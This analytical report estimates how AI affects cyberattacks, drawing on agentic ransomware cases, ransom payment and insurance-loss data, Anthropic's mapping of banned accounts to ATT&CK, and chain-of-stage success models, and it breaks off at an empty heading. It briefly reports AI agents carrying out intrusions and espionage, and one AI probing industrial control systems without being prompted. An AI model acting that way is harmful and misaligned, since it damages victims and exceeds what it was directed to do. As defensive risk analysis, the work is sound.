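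People also did more than Resilience's description suggests. Clark told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that a human had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also used an administrator's password it had not found during the attack, so someone had probably obtained it earlier. The case is strong evidence that an agent can carry out the destructive part of an attack, but it gives no reason to think AI makes victims more likely to pay. Sysdig later reported that the same operator had turned to ransomware built to destroy trained AI models.

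In the ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated, the human attacker had an AI agent write an 80-page audit of the victim's security failings. Such a document could pressure a company to pay, but Unit 42 doesn't report whether the victim did. Such cases still seem unusual. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) summarises research by the security company Proofpoint, which found that attackers mostly use AI for the early stages, such as phishing and reconnaissance.

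### Victims, payment rates and totals

The number of claimed ransomware victims reached a record in the third quarter of 2026. The security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims named on gangs' websites (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). Its rival GuidePoint counted 2,760 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*), and the research site Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

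These counts depend heavily on what criminals choose to publish. Victims who pay quickly may never appear, and some published cases are not new. In July, one gang published a large batch of cases that seem to have been older. Resilience investigated a claimed breach of an online retailer's customer database and found that the attacker had only logged in to customers' accounts with old passwords and added previously leaked data.

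Estimates of the share of victims who pay vary even more, mainly because they cover different groups. Coveware and GuidePoint report on their own clients. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives Chainalysis' estimate, and *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) gives Verizon's. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) and Proofpoint use surveys.

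| Source | Victims covered | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its own cases, third quarter of 2026 | Just over 20% |
| GuidePoint, in Hinton | 29 negotiations, third quarter of 2026 | Just under 21% |
| Chainalysis, in The Record | Ransomware victims, 2025 | 28% |
| Verizon, in Trent | Ransomware breaches in its 2026 edition | 31% |
| Sophos | Surveyed victims whose data attackers had encrypted | 48% |
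| Proofpoint, in SC Media | Surveyed victims worldwide | 54% |

An analyst should choose the figure that fits the scenario instead of averaging the figures. If the intruder encrypts the pump firm's ordering system, Sophos' 48% is the closest match, though it may be high. For theft alone, the best figure is probably the 15% that Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports for the second quarter of 2026.

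Most people cite Chainalysis for the total paid in ransoms. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Chainalysis collects the addresses of criminals' wallets from ransom notes, dark-web posts and incident-response firms, then looks at the payments those wallets received. It had traced about $820 million for 2025, which is 8% less than its revised total for 2024 ($892 million) but about 1% more than its first estimate for that year ($813 million). Comparing the first estimates is fairer, because the 2024 total grew as more payments came to light and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to grow too, to $900 million.

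Worldwide ransomware payments in 2023 were probably higher than Chainalysis' early estimate of $1.1 billion, reported in ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that collects financial firms' reports of suspicious activity, also counted about $1.1 billion for that year. Reports to one country's government can't cover every ransom in the world, so the worldwide estimate must have missed some.

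Ransom payment sizes are too erratic to show much about AI's effect. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the median payment reported by Coveware rose 167% to $400,000, while the average fell 45% to about $1.03 million. GuidePoint's reported average rose 34% in a year, but only about six of its clients paid in the latest quarter.

### What insurance claims add

Insurers see losses that never appear on a leak site, including those of victims who refuse to pay. Resilience publishes the number of claims per 100 policies, the share of claims that led to a loss and the average size of those losses. Multiplying the three gives the loss per 100 policies, which can then be divided by cause:

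| Half-year | All losses | Without losses that came through suppliers | Phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | $2.6m | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Second half of 2024 | $2.5m | $2.1m | $1.0m |
| First half of 2025 | $1.9m | $1.3m | $0.9m |
| Second half of 2025 | $1.2m | $1.2m | $0.9m |
| First half of 2026 | $0.7m | $0.7m | $0.6m |

The share of losses from deceiving people rose from 17.7% to 85.3% in two years, mainly because the large supplier losses of early 2024 disappeared. In dollars per policy, losses from deception rose by only about a third over the same period and have fallen since late 2024. Resilience emphasises the rise in share and says AI's clearest effect is to make deception more convincing.

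The latest figures will rise as claims mature, but total losses for the first half of 2026 would have to grow 3.6 times to match those for the first half of 2024. Resilience's clients average about $2 billion in annual revenue, so their losses are a poor guide to the pump firm's.

Resilience found no losses from AI-specific attacks in the first half of 2026 and no claim that involved a fully automated attack. That doesn't rule out losses in which AI helped, because an insurer usually can't tell whether a criminal used AI to write a phishing email. In one case where the AI was obvious, criminals cloned the voices of a chief executive and a lawyer and persuaded a finance chief to wire money. Resilience recovered the full amount through the banks.

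Other data are less reassuring. Sophos found that the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack, excluding any ransom, had risen 11% to $1.7 million. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks in its survey, up from 50%. More recently, EconoTimes' *Beazley Finds Ransomware Cases Rose 38% as Exposed Services Were Targeted* (2026) reports that ransomware cases at Beazley Security, owned by another insurer, rose about 38% in the third quarter of 2026. More cases may or may not lead to higher losses.

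### Have losses risen with AI's abilities?

Claimed attacks have risen, but the money attackers collect has not clearly risen with them. The range results suggested that a criminal with an agent could attack 75 to 93 firms in the time it used to take to attack 40. If every gang did so and the same share of victims paid, the total paid would roughly double. A low payment rate wouldn't prevent this, since 20% of 80 firms is twice 20% of 40.

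No increase on that scale has appeared. inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender counted 4,641 claimed attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, only 6% more than a year earlier. Check Point's count rose faster, by a third from the first quarter to the third, but that is still well short of doubling.

The simplest explanation is that attackers adopt AI slowly. The 26 agent-run intrusions that CrowdStrike tracked in 30 days equal about 3% of the victims listed on leak sites in September. CrowdStrike sees only some intrusions, and the 26 may not all have been ransomware, but agents would have to be much more common than this to change the totals noticeably. Resilience also expects losses to lag behind the technology. Its data end in June, before most of the rise that CrowdStrike recorded. Incident responders could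 test this explanation by looking for traces of AI in every case, then comparing losses in cases with and without them.

Perhaps **defences offset attackers' gains from AI**. Among Resilience's clients that report on their security, the share with backups that nobody can alter rose from 79.9% to 85.2% in a year, so the share without them fell by about a quarter. To test this explanation, researchers would need to count footholds, thefts and encryptions at the same group of firms over time. If footholds doubled while completed thefts stayed level, defences inside the network would be the likely reason.

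**Payment may also limit the result.** Claimed attacks rose 50% in 2025 while the total paid hardly changed, so the average claimed attack earned about a third less. One possible reason is that each new theft makes the next one less valuable. Coveware reports that companies have grown tired of mass data thefts, in which criminals may steal the same records more than once a year.

In 2021, the gang CL0P stole data from more than 100 organisations using a zero-day that reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of the victims paid, probably tens of millions of dollars in total. Getting the zero-day free from an AI model would have raised the gang's profit by a few per cent at most, whereas a fall in the payment rate from 25% to 15% would have cut its income by 40%.

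Payment rates by type of attack and size of victim would help test this explanation, as would the prices and sales of stolen access. Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* finds that payments to people who sell access usually rise about 30 days before ransom payments do. If payments for access kept rising but ransom payments stopped following, something would be holding attackers back after entry, but this pattern wouldn't show whether it was defences or victims' refusal to pay.

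Finally, **the losses may be badly counted**. Ransom totals leave out lost output and repairs. For example, the casino company MGM refused to pay a ransom after an attack in 2023 but estimated its losses at more than $100 million. Better figures would require victims to report all their costs in the same way, and insurers to compare claims of the same age.

Slow adoption probably explains most of the missing losses up to mid-2026, while victims' refusal to pay is a better explanation for the gap between attacks and payments in 2025, when few gangs had agents. But flat payments don't prove that AI had no effect. If the share of victims who pay fell from 28% to 21% for unrelated reasons, gangs would need a third more victims to earn the same amount, and they might have used AI to find them.

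### Attacks that need no ransom

Payment rates are irrelevant to thefts that don't need the victim's consent. For these, the best measure is the amount that thieves keep after recoveries and laundering costs. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. That is more than twice the total ransoms that Chainalysis traced worldwide.

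Espionage is harder to measure because a successful spy may leave no visible loss. Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers a major AI-led cyberattack* describes an operation, detected in September 2025, that used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and automated work including data extraction. Such a case would not appear on a leak site or in payment totals. An analyst could instead estimate how many of the chosen targets lose the information the spy wanted, how long the spy stays undetected, and how much of the stolen material anyone can use. AI may matter a great deal for the last of these, because a spy who steals a million documents in a foreign language needs some way to read them, while an extortionist needs only a few damaging files.

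For sabotage, the relevant measures are how long the victim's operations stop, how much the victim can't restore and how much recovery costs. A mistake by the AI that ruins extortion may not hinder sabotage. For example, losing the encryption key spoiled JADEPUFFER's attack as extortion, but a saboteur wouldn't have needed the key.

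## Checking the estimates against records of misuse

In April 2026 MITRE added a technique to ATT&CK that covers attackers using public AI services to research a target before an attack. Much of this research happens where the target can't see it, according to MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026). The companies that run the models can see it, so their records are a useful check on the estimates for each stage. Anthropic published a detailed set of these records in June 2026.

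### How Anthropic chose and coded the accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had flagged some and Anthropic's investigators had found others. The researchers summarised what each account had done, picked out the techniques in each summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering all 14 tactics in that version.

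The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose the ones with enough detail to identify techniques, which probably favours long projects over accounts banned after a single request. An attacker with three accounts is counted three times, and may look like three people who each worked on part of an attack. The sample also omits attackers who escaped detection, used only other companies' models, or ran a model on their own machines.

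The Verizon figures on malware and phishing in the section on entry come from the first 11 months of the same data, so agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation.

### What the accounts used AI for

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defence evasion (all techniques) | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
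| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement made up only 0.7% of the observations (roughly 97), privilege escalation 2.4%, and exfiltration and impact 2.8% each. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI more in the early stages of an attack than in later ones.

That conclusion needs care because ATT&CK's tactics classify behaviour by its purpose, not by when the attacker asked for help with it. A criminal who asks for a program to collect files from infected computers is still preparing his attack, but the request counts as collection. Much of the defence evasion is probably preparation too, since people usually disguise malware before they send it. So the 55.9% in the table doesn't mean that more than half of these attackers used AI inside a victim's network. The data fit a distinction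 between preparation and live work better than one between early and late tactics. Lateral movement is informative here because much of it is hard to prepare in advance.

Part of the gap arises because ATT&CK used to list about five times as many techniques for defence evasion as for lateral movement, which gave coders more chances to record evasion. But 13 times as many accounts used AI for evasion as for lateral movement, so the length of the lists is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

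An analyst also can't carry the 84.4% over to the current version of ATT&CK. Some techniques now appear under both of the tactics that replaced defence evasion (Positive Technologies, *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, 2026), so the analyst would have to recode the accounts.

### Why frequent use is not the same as uplift

These figures count how many people used AI for something, but measuring uplift would require a comparison with similar attackers who had no AI.

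Frequent use may only mean that AI is cheap and convenient. Verizon found that existing programs could already do most of what these users wanted. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attackers, 690 use AI to develop tools and save two hours each, while 65 use it inside a network and save 24 hours each, as in the more optimistic of the earlier estimates. If each attacker targets only one firm, the first group saves 1,380 hours and the second saves 1,560. The gap grows with each additional firm, because attackers only need to write the tools once but have to repeat the work inside each network.

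Rare use is harder to interpret, because it has several possible explanations with different implications:

| Why few accounts used AI for lateral movement | What it would imply | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Few of these attackers ever got into a network | Uplift could be large for those who did | The number of accounts with signs of a foothold |
| Claude refused, or Anthropic banned the account first | A model with weaker safeguards might help more | Refusals by stage, and the stage reached when the ban came |
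| Anthropic missed it | Real use was higher | Intrusions for which both the victim's and the developer's records exist |
| Attackers had good tools already, or had no need to spread | Uplift was small | The tools and aims in similar intrusions without AI |
| The models weren't good enough yet | Uplift was small then but may be large now | The same count for newer models |

The first explanation could make a large difference. The 54 attackers who used AI for lateral movement would be about one in fifteen if all 832 had got into a network, but more than half if only 100 had. Bans could also have a large effect, because an attacker who loses their account after asking for malware won't ask for help with a network they would have entered later.

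The counts are most useful as rough evidence of adoption, which an analyst needs to know as well as uplift. If AI doubles an attacker's chance of moving through a network, but only 6.5% of otherwise similar attackers use it for that, the average success rate rises by 6.5%. The share of all attackers using AI this way was probably lower, since everyone in this sample was already using AI for something. This fits the earlier explanation that slow adoption kept losses from rising much before mid-2026. Low adoption is no reason to lower the estimate of how much an agent can help an attacker who uses one.

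### The risk score

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score. It has three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers the clarity of the attacker's intent, technical skill, intelligence about the attacker and attempts to avoid detection. Claude graded the skill from the attacker's prompts and use of tools.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** is about the AI rather than the victim. It covers how far the model could enable the harm, with more points for interfaces that can automate actions, such as Claude Code.
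- **Impact (up to 30 points)** covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by automated classifiers and investigators.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the total is zero if any of them is zero. A chain model also multiplies, because an attack fails if any required stage fails. Guru and colleagues add instead, because they wanted to find cases that deserve attention even when something is missing or unknown, such as an attacker who has written working malware but has no known victim. Multiplying would give this attacker a score of zero until someone was harmed.

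Adding the component scores can rank accounts differently from multiplying them. If we add, an account with 35 points for threat, 35 for vulnerability and none for impact scores 70, while one with 20 points for each scores 60. If we instead convert each component to a fraction of its maximum and multiply, the first account scores 0 and the second about 0.22. Adding makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, and multiplying makes sense for estimating who will succeed.

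Guru and colleagues accept that their scores don't predict success, so an analyst can't put them into a chain model or treat a score of 60 as twice the danger of a score of 30. The scores don't measure uplift either, although Guru and colleagues sometimes describe them that way. The second part comes closest, but it assesses what the model could contribute without estimating what the attacker would have managed alone.

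### Does lateral movement mark the riskiest attackers?

The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor and say no other technique came close.

Some of this result may be built into the score. Guru and colleagues write that activities such as lateral movement "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". This could mean that the formula adds points for these techniques, or only that the accounts using them had high scores. If the formula adds points, the finding is at least partly circular. For example, if a request for help with lateral movement added ten points to an account's score, these 54 accounts would score about ten points higher than others even if they were ordinary in every other way.

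The problem remains under the second reading. An attacker moving between machines has already broken into a network, so there is probably a victim, and investigators will tend to award more points for impact. The model that grades requests may also rate those about a live network as more skilled.

Guru and colleagues checked for one kind of circularity by removing technical skill from the score. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. But skill is one of four factors that share the 35 points for threat. If the four count equally, skill is worth less than nine points out of 100, and removing so few points will seldom change the order much. The check shows that the ranking doesn't depend on skill, but not whether it would change without the points that depend on technique or on the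 presence of a victim.

A better test would compare the 54 accounts with the others on a measure that isn't part of the score, such as the number of confirmed victims or the amount of stolen data. It would also compare them with other attackers who had got into a network. Lateral movement may well be a sign of a more dangerous attacker, since the intrusions in Argentina and elsewhere show how much damage agents can do after entry, but the ten-point gap adds little to that evidence.

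### The rise from 33% to 56%

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. AI use also shifted towards work inside networks. Its use to discover accounts on a compromised system rose 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell 8.6%.

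These shifts look too small to explain the rise by themselves. The median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves, and Guru and colleagues describe the overall pattern of heavy use in early stages and light use in late ones as stable. The rise may be partly due to measuring the share of accounts above a cut-off, which can change a lot after a small change in scores. If the scores form a bell curve with about two-thirds of accounts within 12 points of the average, a seven-point increase in the average would be enough to produce the rise.

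Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed to the rise in scores. If investigators got better at spotting victims or judging intent, similar accounts would have scored higher in the second half. Growing use of Claude Code could also have raised scores, because the formula gives it extra points. That explanation is less convincing, since Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk between users of different interfaces. Rescoring a sample from each half, with the dates hidden and the same amount of information about each account, would help show how much of the rise was real.

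A more useful finding for choosing an attacker in a scenario is that, according to Anthropic, the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. An AI model can write somebody a program that uses a dozen techniques even if they couldn't name any of them. A long list of techniques in an incident report therefore doesn't show that the attacker was a professional.

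### What ATT&CK has no name for

The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. That account used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues argue that the campaign stood out because an agent linked the techniques, carrying out one step, reading the result and choosing the next. ATT&CK had no entry for this linking. All 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK's catalogue of techniques, which was almost inevitable because the method counted behaviour by matching it to that catalogue.

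Anthropic has been discussing the gap with MITRE, and Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing tactics. MITRE has since added several entries about AI, but apparently none for an agent that runs several stages of an attack by itself. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists nine additions in the October version, including direct and indirect prompt injection, which means feeding an AI system instructions that make it misbehave. 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, also lists data theft by AI agents. Neither source names an addition that covers an agent running several stages.

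Without an agreed name for agents linking stages together, it is hard to count how often they do it, and much of their effect may come from it. On the cyber ranges, too, models that did well on separate tasks often failed to complete whole attacks. There is still a case for leaving it out of ATT&CK, because ATT&CK helps defenders recognise what happens on their systems, and a login by an agent can look just like a login by a person.

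The breach of Mexican government systems, which MITRE added to ATT&CK in October, is a good example. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* describes an attacker who used commercial AI to compromise 11 government organisations and a municipal water utility. The AI identified a neighbouring industrial control environment, although nobody had prompted it about industrial equipment. ATT&CK can classify the search as discovery, but that label doesn't show that the AI searched unprompted. An analyst can record this by adding a column to the list of stages for whether a person, a script or an agent chose each step and how strong the evidence is.

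### Records from other companies

Newer reports suggest that live use has grown since Anthropic's data ended in March. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises on dealing with intruders who use ARTEX and similar agent software. Jones (2026) reports in *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* that researchers have tracked such tools in several espionage campaigns.

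However, intrusion reports and AI developers' records of banned accounts would differ even if they covered the same attackers. A developer's records can include someone who asks for malware but never uses it, and who therefore never appears in a victim's records. Intruders can also run downloaded models, which can keep them out of developers' records. As a result, AI will tend to look more important after entry in intrusion reports and before entry in developers' records.

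Counts from other developers, such as Google and OpenAI, would be a closer comparison with Anthropic's if they used the same version of ATT&CK, the same unit (accounts rather than requests, say) and similar rules for choosing cases. They could also help explain why lateral movement was so rare. If it were much more common among people misusing an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, refusals and early bans would probably explain much of its rarity in Anthropic's data.

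## Combining the stages into one probability of success

Records of misuse show where attackers use AI, but an analyst also needs to know how much AI's help at one stage changes the whole attack's chance of success. Analysts usually start with a chain model, in which an attack succeeds only if every required stage does. They multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the chance for the whole attack.

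### Multiplying along the chain

Suppose 60 of every 100 intruders get into a network, and half of those who get in manage to run their own code there. Thirty of the 100 have then passed both stages, which is 60% × 50%. For an attack with three stages, the general rule is:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2)

A longer attack adds more terms. The rule is exact even when the stages depend on each other, because each probability applies only to the attackers who have passed all the earlier stages.

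SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives a full set of figures for one kind of ransomware attack. A group of about ten professional criminals, working without significant help from AI, exploits a flaw in an internet-facing system at a firm with 75 to 250 employees, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. In the table, a stage's headroom is how much the overall probability of success would rise if that stage were certain to succeed.

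| Stage | Chance of success | Plausible range | Attempts left out of 1,000 | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% | 600 | 1.67 |
| Execution (running code) | 50% | 20–90% | 300 | 2.00 |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25–90% | 210 | 1.43 |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% | 179 | 1.18 |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% | 116 | 1.54 |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% | 104 | 1.11 |
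| Command and control | 90% | 80–100% | 94 | 1.11 |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% | 80 | 1.18 |
| Impact (encryption) | 80% | 60–90% | 64 | 1.25 |
| Payment | 30% | 15–50% | 19 | 3.33 |

The table omits reconnaissance and tool preparation because SaferAI sets both at 100%. An attempt begins only once the group has its tools and has found a firm with a suitable flaw.

About 6.4% of attempts succeed technically, and 1.9% end in a payment. Multiplying only the stages that look difficult (initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement, impact and payment) gives 3.3%, which is 1.7 times too high. The other four stages each succeed at least 85% of the time, but together they stop 41% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked.

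These figures are mostly informed guesses with wide ranges. If every technical stage were at the low end of its range, 0.1% of attempts would succeed, compared with 43% if every stage were at the high end. All nine estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction unless the errors have a common cause, such as a wrong idea of how well small firms defend themselves. Analysts therefore usually have a computer draw a random value for each stage, multiply the values, and repeat this many thousands of times to see how the results spread out.

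### Headroom

In a chain, a 10% relative improvement at any stage raises the overall probability of success by 10%. Raising execution from 50% to 55% therefore has the same effect as raising encryption from 80% to 88%. Difficult stages have more room for improvement, however. Execution, for example, can double before it always works, whereas encryption can improve by only a quarter.

Headroom is therefore 1 divided by the stage's chance of success. Making lateral movement certain to succeed would multiply the overall chance of success by about 1.5. Doing the same for the five hardest technical stages would multiply it by about 9, and doing it for all nine technical stages would multiply it by about 15.6. With all nine certain, the attackers would get paid 30% of the time.

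Reliability engineers use a measure closely related to headroom, called the Birnbaum index. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) defines it as the probability that a system fails if a given part has failed, minus the probability that it fails if the part hasn't. To apply the index to an attack, an analyst replaces system failure with attack success, and part failure with stage success. In a chain, the attack can't succeed if the stage fails, so the second probability is zero and the index ranks the stages in the same order as headroom. The index is more useful when there are alternative routes, because an attack can then succeed even if a stage fails.

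Headroom is useful for ruling out claims. If attackers already manage lateral movement 65% of the time, AI can't have tripled their success rate by making lateral movement easier. Headroom is much less useful for predicting where AI will help. Payment has the most headroom in the table, but the victim decides whether to pay, and AI has few ways to change that decision.

Small amounts of headroom also compound. To save its experts' time, SaferAI doesn't ask them about AI's effect on stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time. That is reasonable for any one stage, but the four such stages here have a combined headroom of 1.71, slightly more than that of initial access.

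The ranking is uncertain. Execution's probability of success could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 90%, which puts its headroom between 1.1 and 5, so we can't be very confident that execution has more headroom than initial access.

### Does help away from the bottleneck matter?

AI can usually raise an attack's chance of success by improving stages other than the bottleneck. Execution stops a larger share of attempts than any other technical stage, but making initial access always succeed would still raise the overall chance of success by two-thirds.

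It is right when one attacker wants one target and a fixed barrier blocks the attack. SaferAI cites a survey in which 34% of UK companies kept a backup physically isolated from the internet. If an intruder's plan depends on destroying such a backup over the network, better phishing and faster privilege escalation won't help. The 65% figure for lateral movement may therefore be an average across firms where an intruder can reach everything that matters and firms where no intruder can.

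An attacker who isn't committed to that firm or that plan can use the time AI saves to attack more firms until he finds one without the barrier, or he can look for a way around it.

#### Labour

Suppose an attack takes ten days of work and AI makes six of those days ten times faster. The attack now takes 4.6 days, so the same people can make about 2.2 times as many attempts. Even if AI cut the six days to zero, the other four would remain, so they could make at most 2.5 times as many. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

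The stages that take the most labour need not be the ones that most limit success. SaferAI describes lateral movement, privilege escalation and the search for backups as time-consuming, hands-on work, while attackers can already automate much of the copying and encryption. If those hands-on tasks account for the six days in the example, AI could help attackers more by speeding them up than by making lateral movement always succeed, which would multiply the probability of success by only 1.5.

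Saving labour increases the number of attempts only if a shortage of labour limited them. SaferAI calculated that its ten-person group had time for about six attempts a week, but reduced the figure to three because that many would be hard to manage and some members would have to wait for others. Faster work wouldn't remove either problem, but an AI agent that could manage several attempts at once might.

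Higher success at an early stage can also increase the labour each attempt takes. In SaferAI's estimate, half of attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed, so the average attempt takes 4.25 days. Suppose AI gets every attempt past the first day, and half then fail after five days while half take ten. The share of attempts that take ten days doubles, but the average attempt now takes 7.5 days. With the same total labour, the group makes 43% fewer attempts and achieves only 13% more successes.

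Late failures take more of the attacker's time than early ones. An AI tool that identified the five-day failures on the first day would cut the average attempt to 3.25 days and allow 31% more attempts in the same time, without improving the odds at any stage.

#### Retries

If an attacker has a 10% chance of success against each of 20 firms, and the results are independent, he has an 88% chance of at least one success. The chance that all 20 attacks fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI doubles his chance per firm to 20%, his chance of at least one success rises only to 99%, but his expected number of successes doubles from two to four. An insurer's claims may therefore double even though the change looks small to an analyst worried about a single catastrophic attack.

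Trying the same firm 20 times may help an attacker much less than trying 20 different firms. If the 10% figure means that one firm in ten has a flaw the attacker can use and the rest have none, an attacker who tries a randomly chosen firm 20 times still has only a 10% chance of getting in. A spy who needs one particular network may therefore gain little from retries, while a ransomware gang with the same skills gains a lot because it can move on to other firms.

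Attempts on different firms may not be independent either. Suppose the attacker relies on one exploit, which works against 20% of firms until a security company learns to block it everywhere. If there is a 50% chance that the company has already done so, his average chance per firm is still 10%, but his chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 49%, compared with 88% if the attempts were independent.

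#### Alternative routes

Murray and colleagues distinguish three ways to combine smaller steps within a stage. In an "AND" step, the attacker must succeed at all of them. In an "OR" step, succeeding at any one is enough, and the attacker can try them all. In a "CHOICE" step, succeeding at any one is enough, but the attacker can try only one, for example because using one method of smuggling data out would expose the other.

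For an OR step with two independent routes, the chance that at least one works is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P(route A)) × (1 − P(route B))

Privilege escalation in the ransomware scenario has two such routes, exploiting a software flaw and stealing stored credentials. Suppose each works 45% of the time. An attacker who can try both has about a 70% chance of success, while one who must choose has a 45% chance. If the firm closes one route completely, the attacker's chance falls from 70% to 45%, a reduction of only about a third.

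As with the pump firm's two entry routes, the second route also makes AI's help less valuable. If AI doubles one route's success rate from 45% to 90%, the stage's overall chance of success rises only from 70% to about 95%.

AI can make a bigger difference by opening a route around a barrier that used to stop the attack. For example, an intruder who can't reach a company's isolated backups may still be able to extort it by stealing customer contracts and threatening to publish them.

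When routes share a stage, Murray and colleagues advise calculating the shared part directly. Suppose 60% of intruders get in, and each then has two independent ways to finish, each with a 50% chance of working. At least one works 75% of the time, so overall success is 60% × 75%, or 45%. An analyst who calculates each complete route first (30%) and then combines the two gets 51%, which is too high because it gives the intruder two separate chances to get in.

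### Where multiplication goes wrong

The chain rule is exact only if each probability takes the earlier successes into account, which people find hard to do. According to the essay *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the statistician Nate Silver probably failed to do this when he estimated Donald Trump's chances of winning enough delegates for the presidential nomination. He seems to have judged the later contests by his initial view of Trump, without considering how early victories would change it. Similarly, an intruder who has evaded a firm's antivirus software and taken over an administrator's account is probably skilled or facing weak defenses, so his chances at the next stage are better than average.

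Modest errors of this kind become large over many steps. An expert who guessed 90% for each of the 32 steps on AISI's corporate range would predict that only 3% of attempts finish. To finish 60% of the time, an attacker needs an average success rate above 98% per step. Few people would guess that high, because 90% already seems confident.

When stages are correlated, multiplying their average success rates can understate an intruder's chance of passing them all. For example, an intruder might have a 90% chance of passing each of two stages at weak firms and a 10% chance at strong firms, with half of all firms in each group. The average is 50% at each stage, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true probability is 41%, because 90% of intruders who pass the first stage are at weak firms, so 82% of all who pass it also pass the second. With five such stages, multiplying the averages gives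 3%, while the true probability is about 30%.

Correlation can also make headroom misleading. In the two-stage example, perfecting the first stage raises overall success from 41% to only 50%, although the stage's headroom of 2 suggests a rise to 82%. If AI gets every intruder past the first stage, many of the additional intruders who reach the second stage will be at strong firms, so the average chance of success there falls from 82% to 50%. When some firms are much weaker than others, the actual gain may be far below the upper limit that headroom gives.

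Murray and colleagues suggest adding shared causes, such as the attacker's skill, to the model as factors that influence several stages, but they left such refinements out of their cyber work for simplicity. A simple version calculates the whole chain separately for weak and strong firms, then averages the two results, weighted by the number of firms in each group. This takes little extra work and avoids most of the problem.

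SaferAI asks its experts to estimate the probability of success at each stage given only success at the previous one. This is correct if an attacker must pass all the earlier stages to pass the previous one. In practice, an expert who estimates the probability of exfiltration given a working control channel also has to remember that the intruder already has administrator rights.

**Repeated tactics** also make the overall probability hard to estimate, because a method that has worked once will often work again. An intruder may, for example, need lateral movement several times. If the first move has a 90% chance of success and each of two later moves has a 99% chance, all three succeed 88% of the time, compared with 73% if each had a 90% chance. SaferAI asks for one figure that covers all uses of a tactic, which keeps the chain short but requires the expert to guess how many uses there will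 be and how much easier the later ones will be.

A chain in which every stage either works or fails leaves out **partial success**. In the ransomware scenario, an attack that encrypts everything but steals nothing counts as a complete failure, even though some victims would pay to get their files back. About 104 of every 1,000 attempts reach the point where the group can try to steal or encrypt files. If theft and encryption succeed independently at SaferAI's rates, 64 attempts achieve both and another 36 achieve only one. If 30% of victims pay when they face both threats and 15% pay when they face one, the group gets about 25 payments per 1,000 attempts, compared with 19 when partial successes count as failures.

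AI may particularly affect these partial results, as when JADEPUFFER's agent lost the encryption key. An analyst who needs only the total number of payments can add the partial results as extra branches at the end of the chain, as in the calculation above.

### A sevenfold gap

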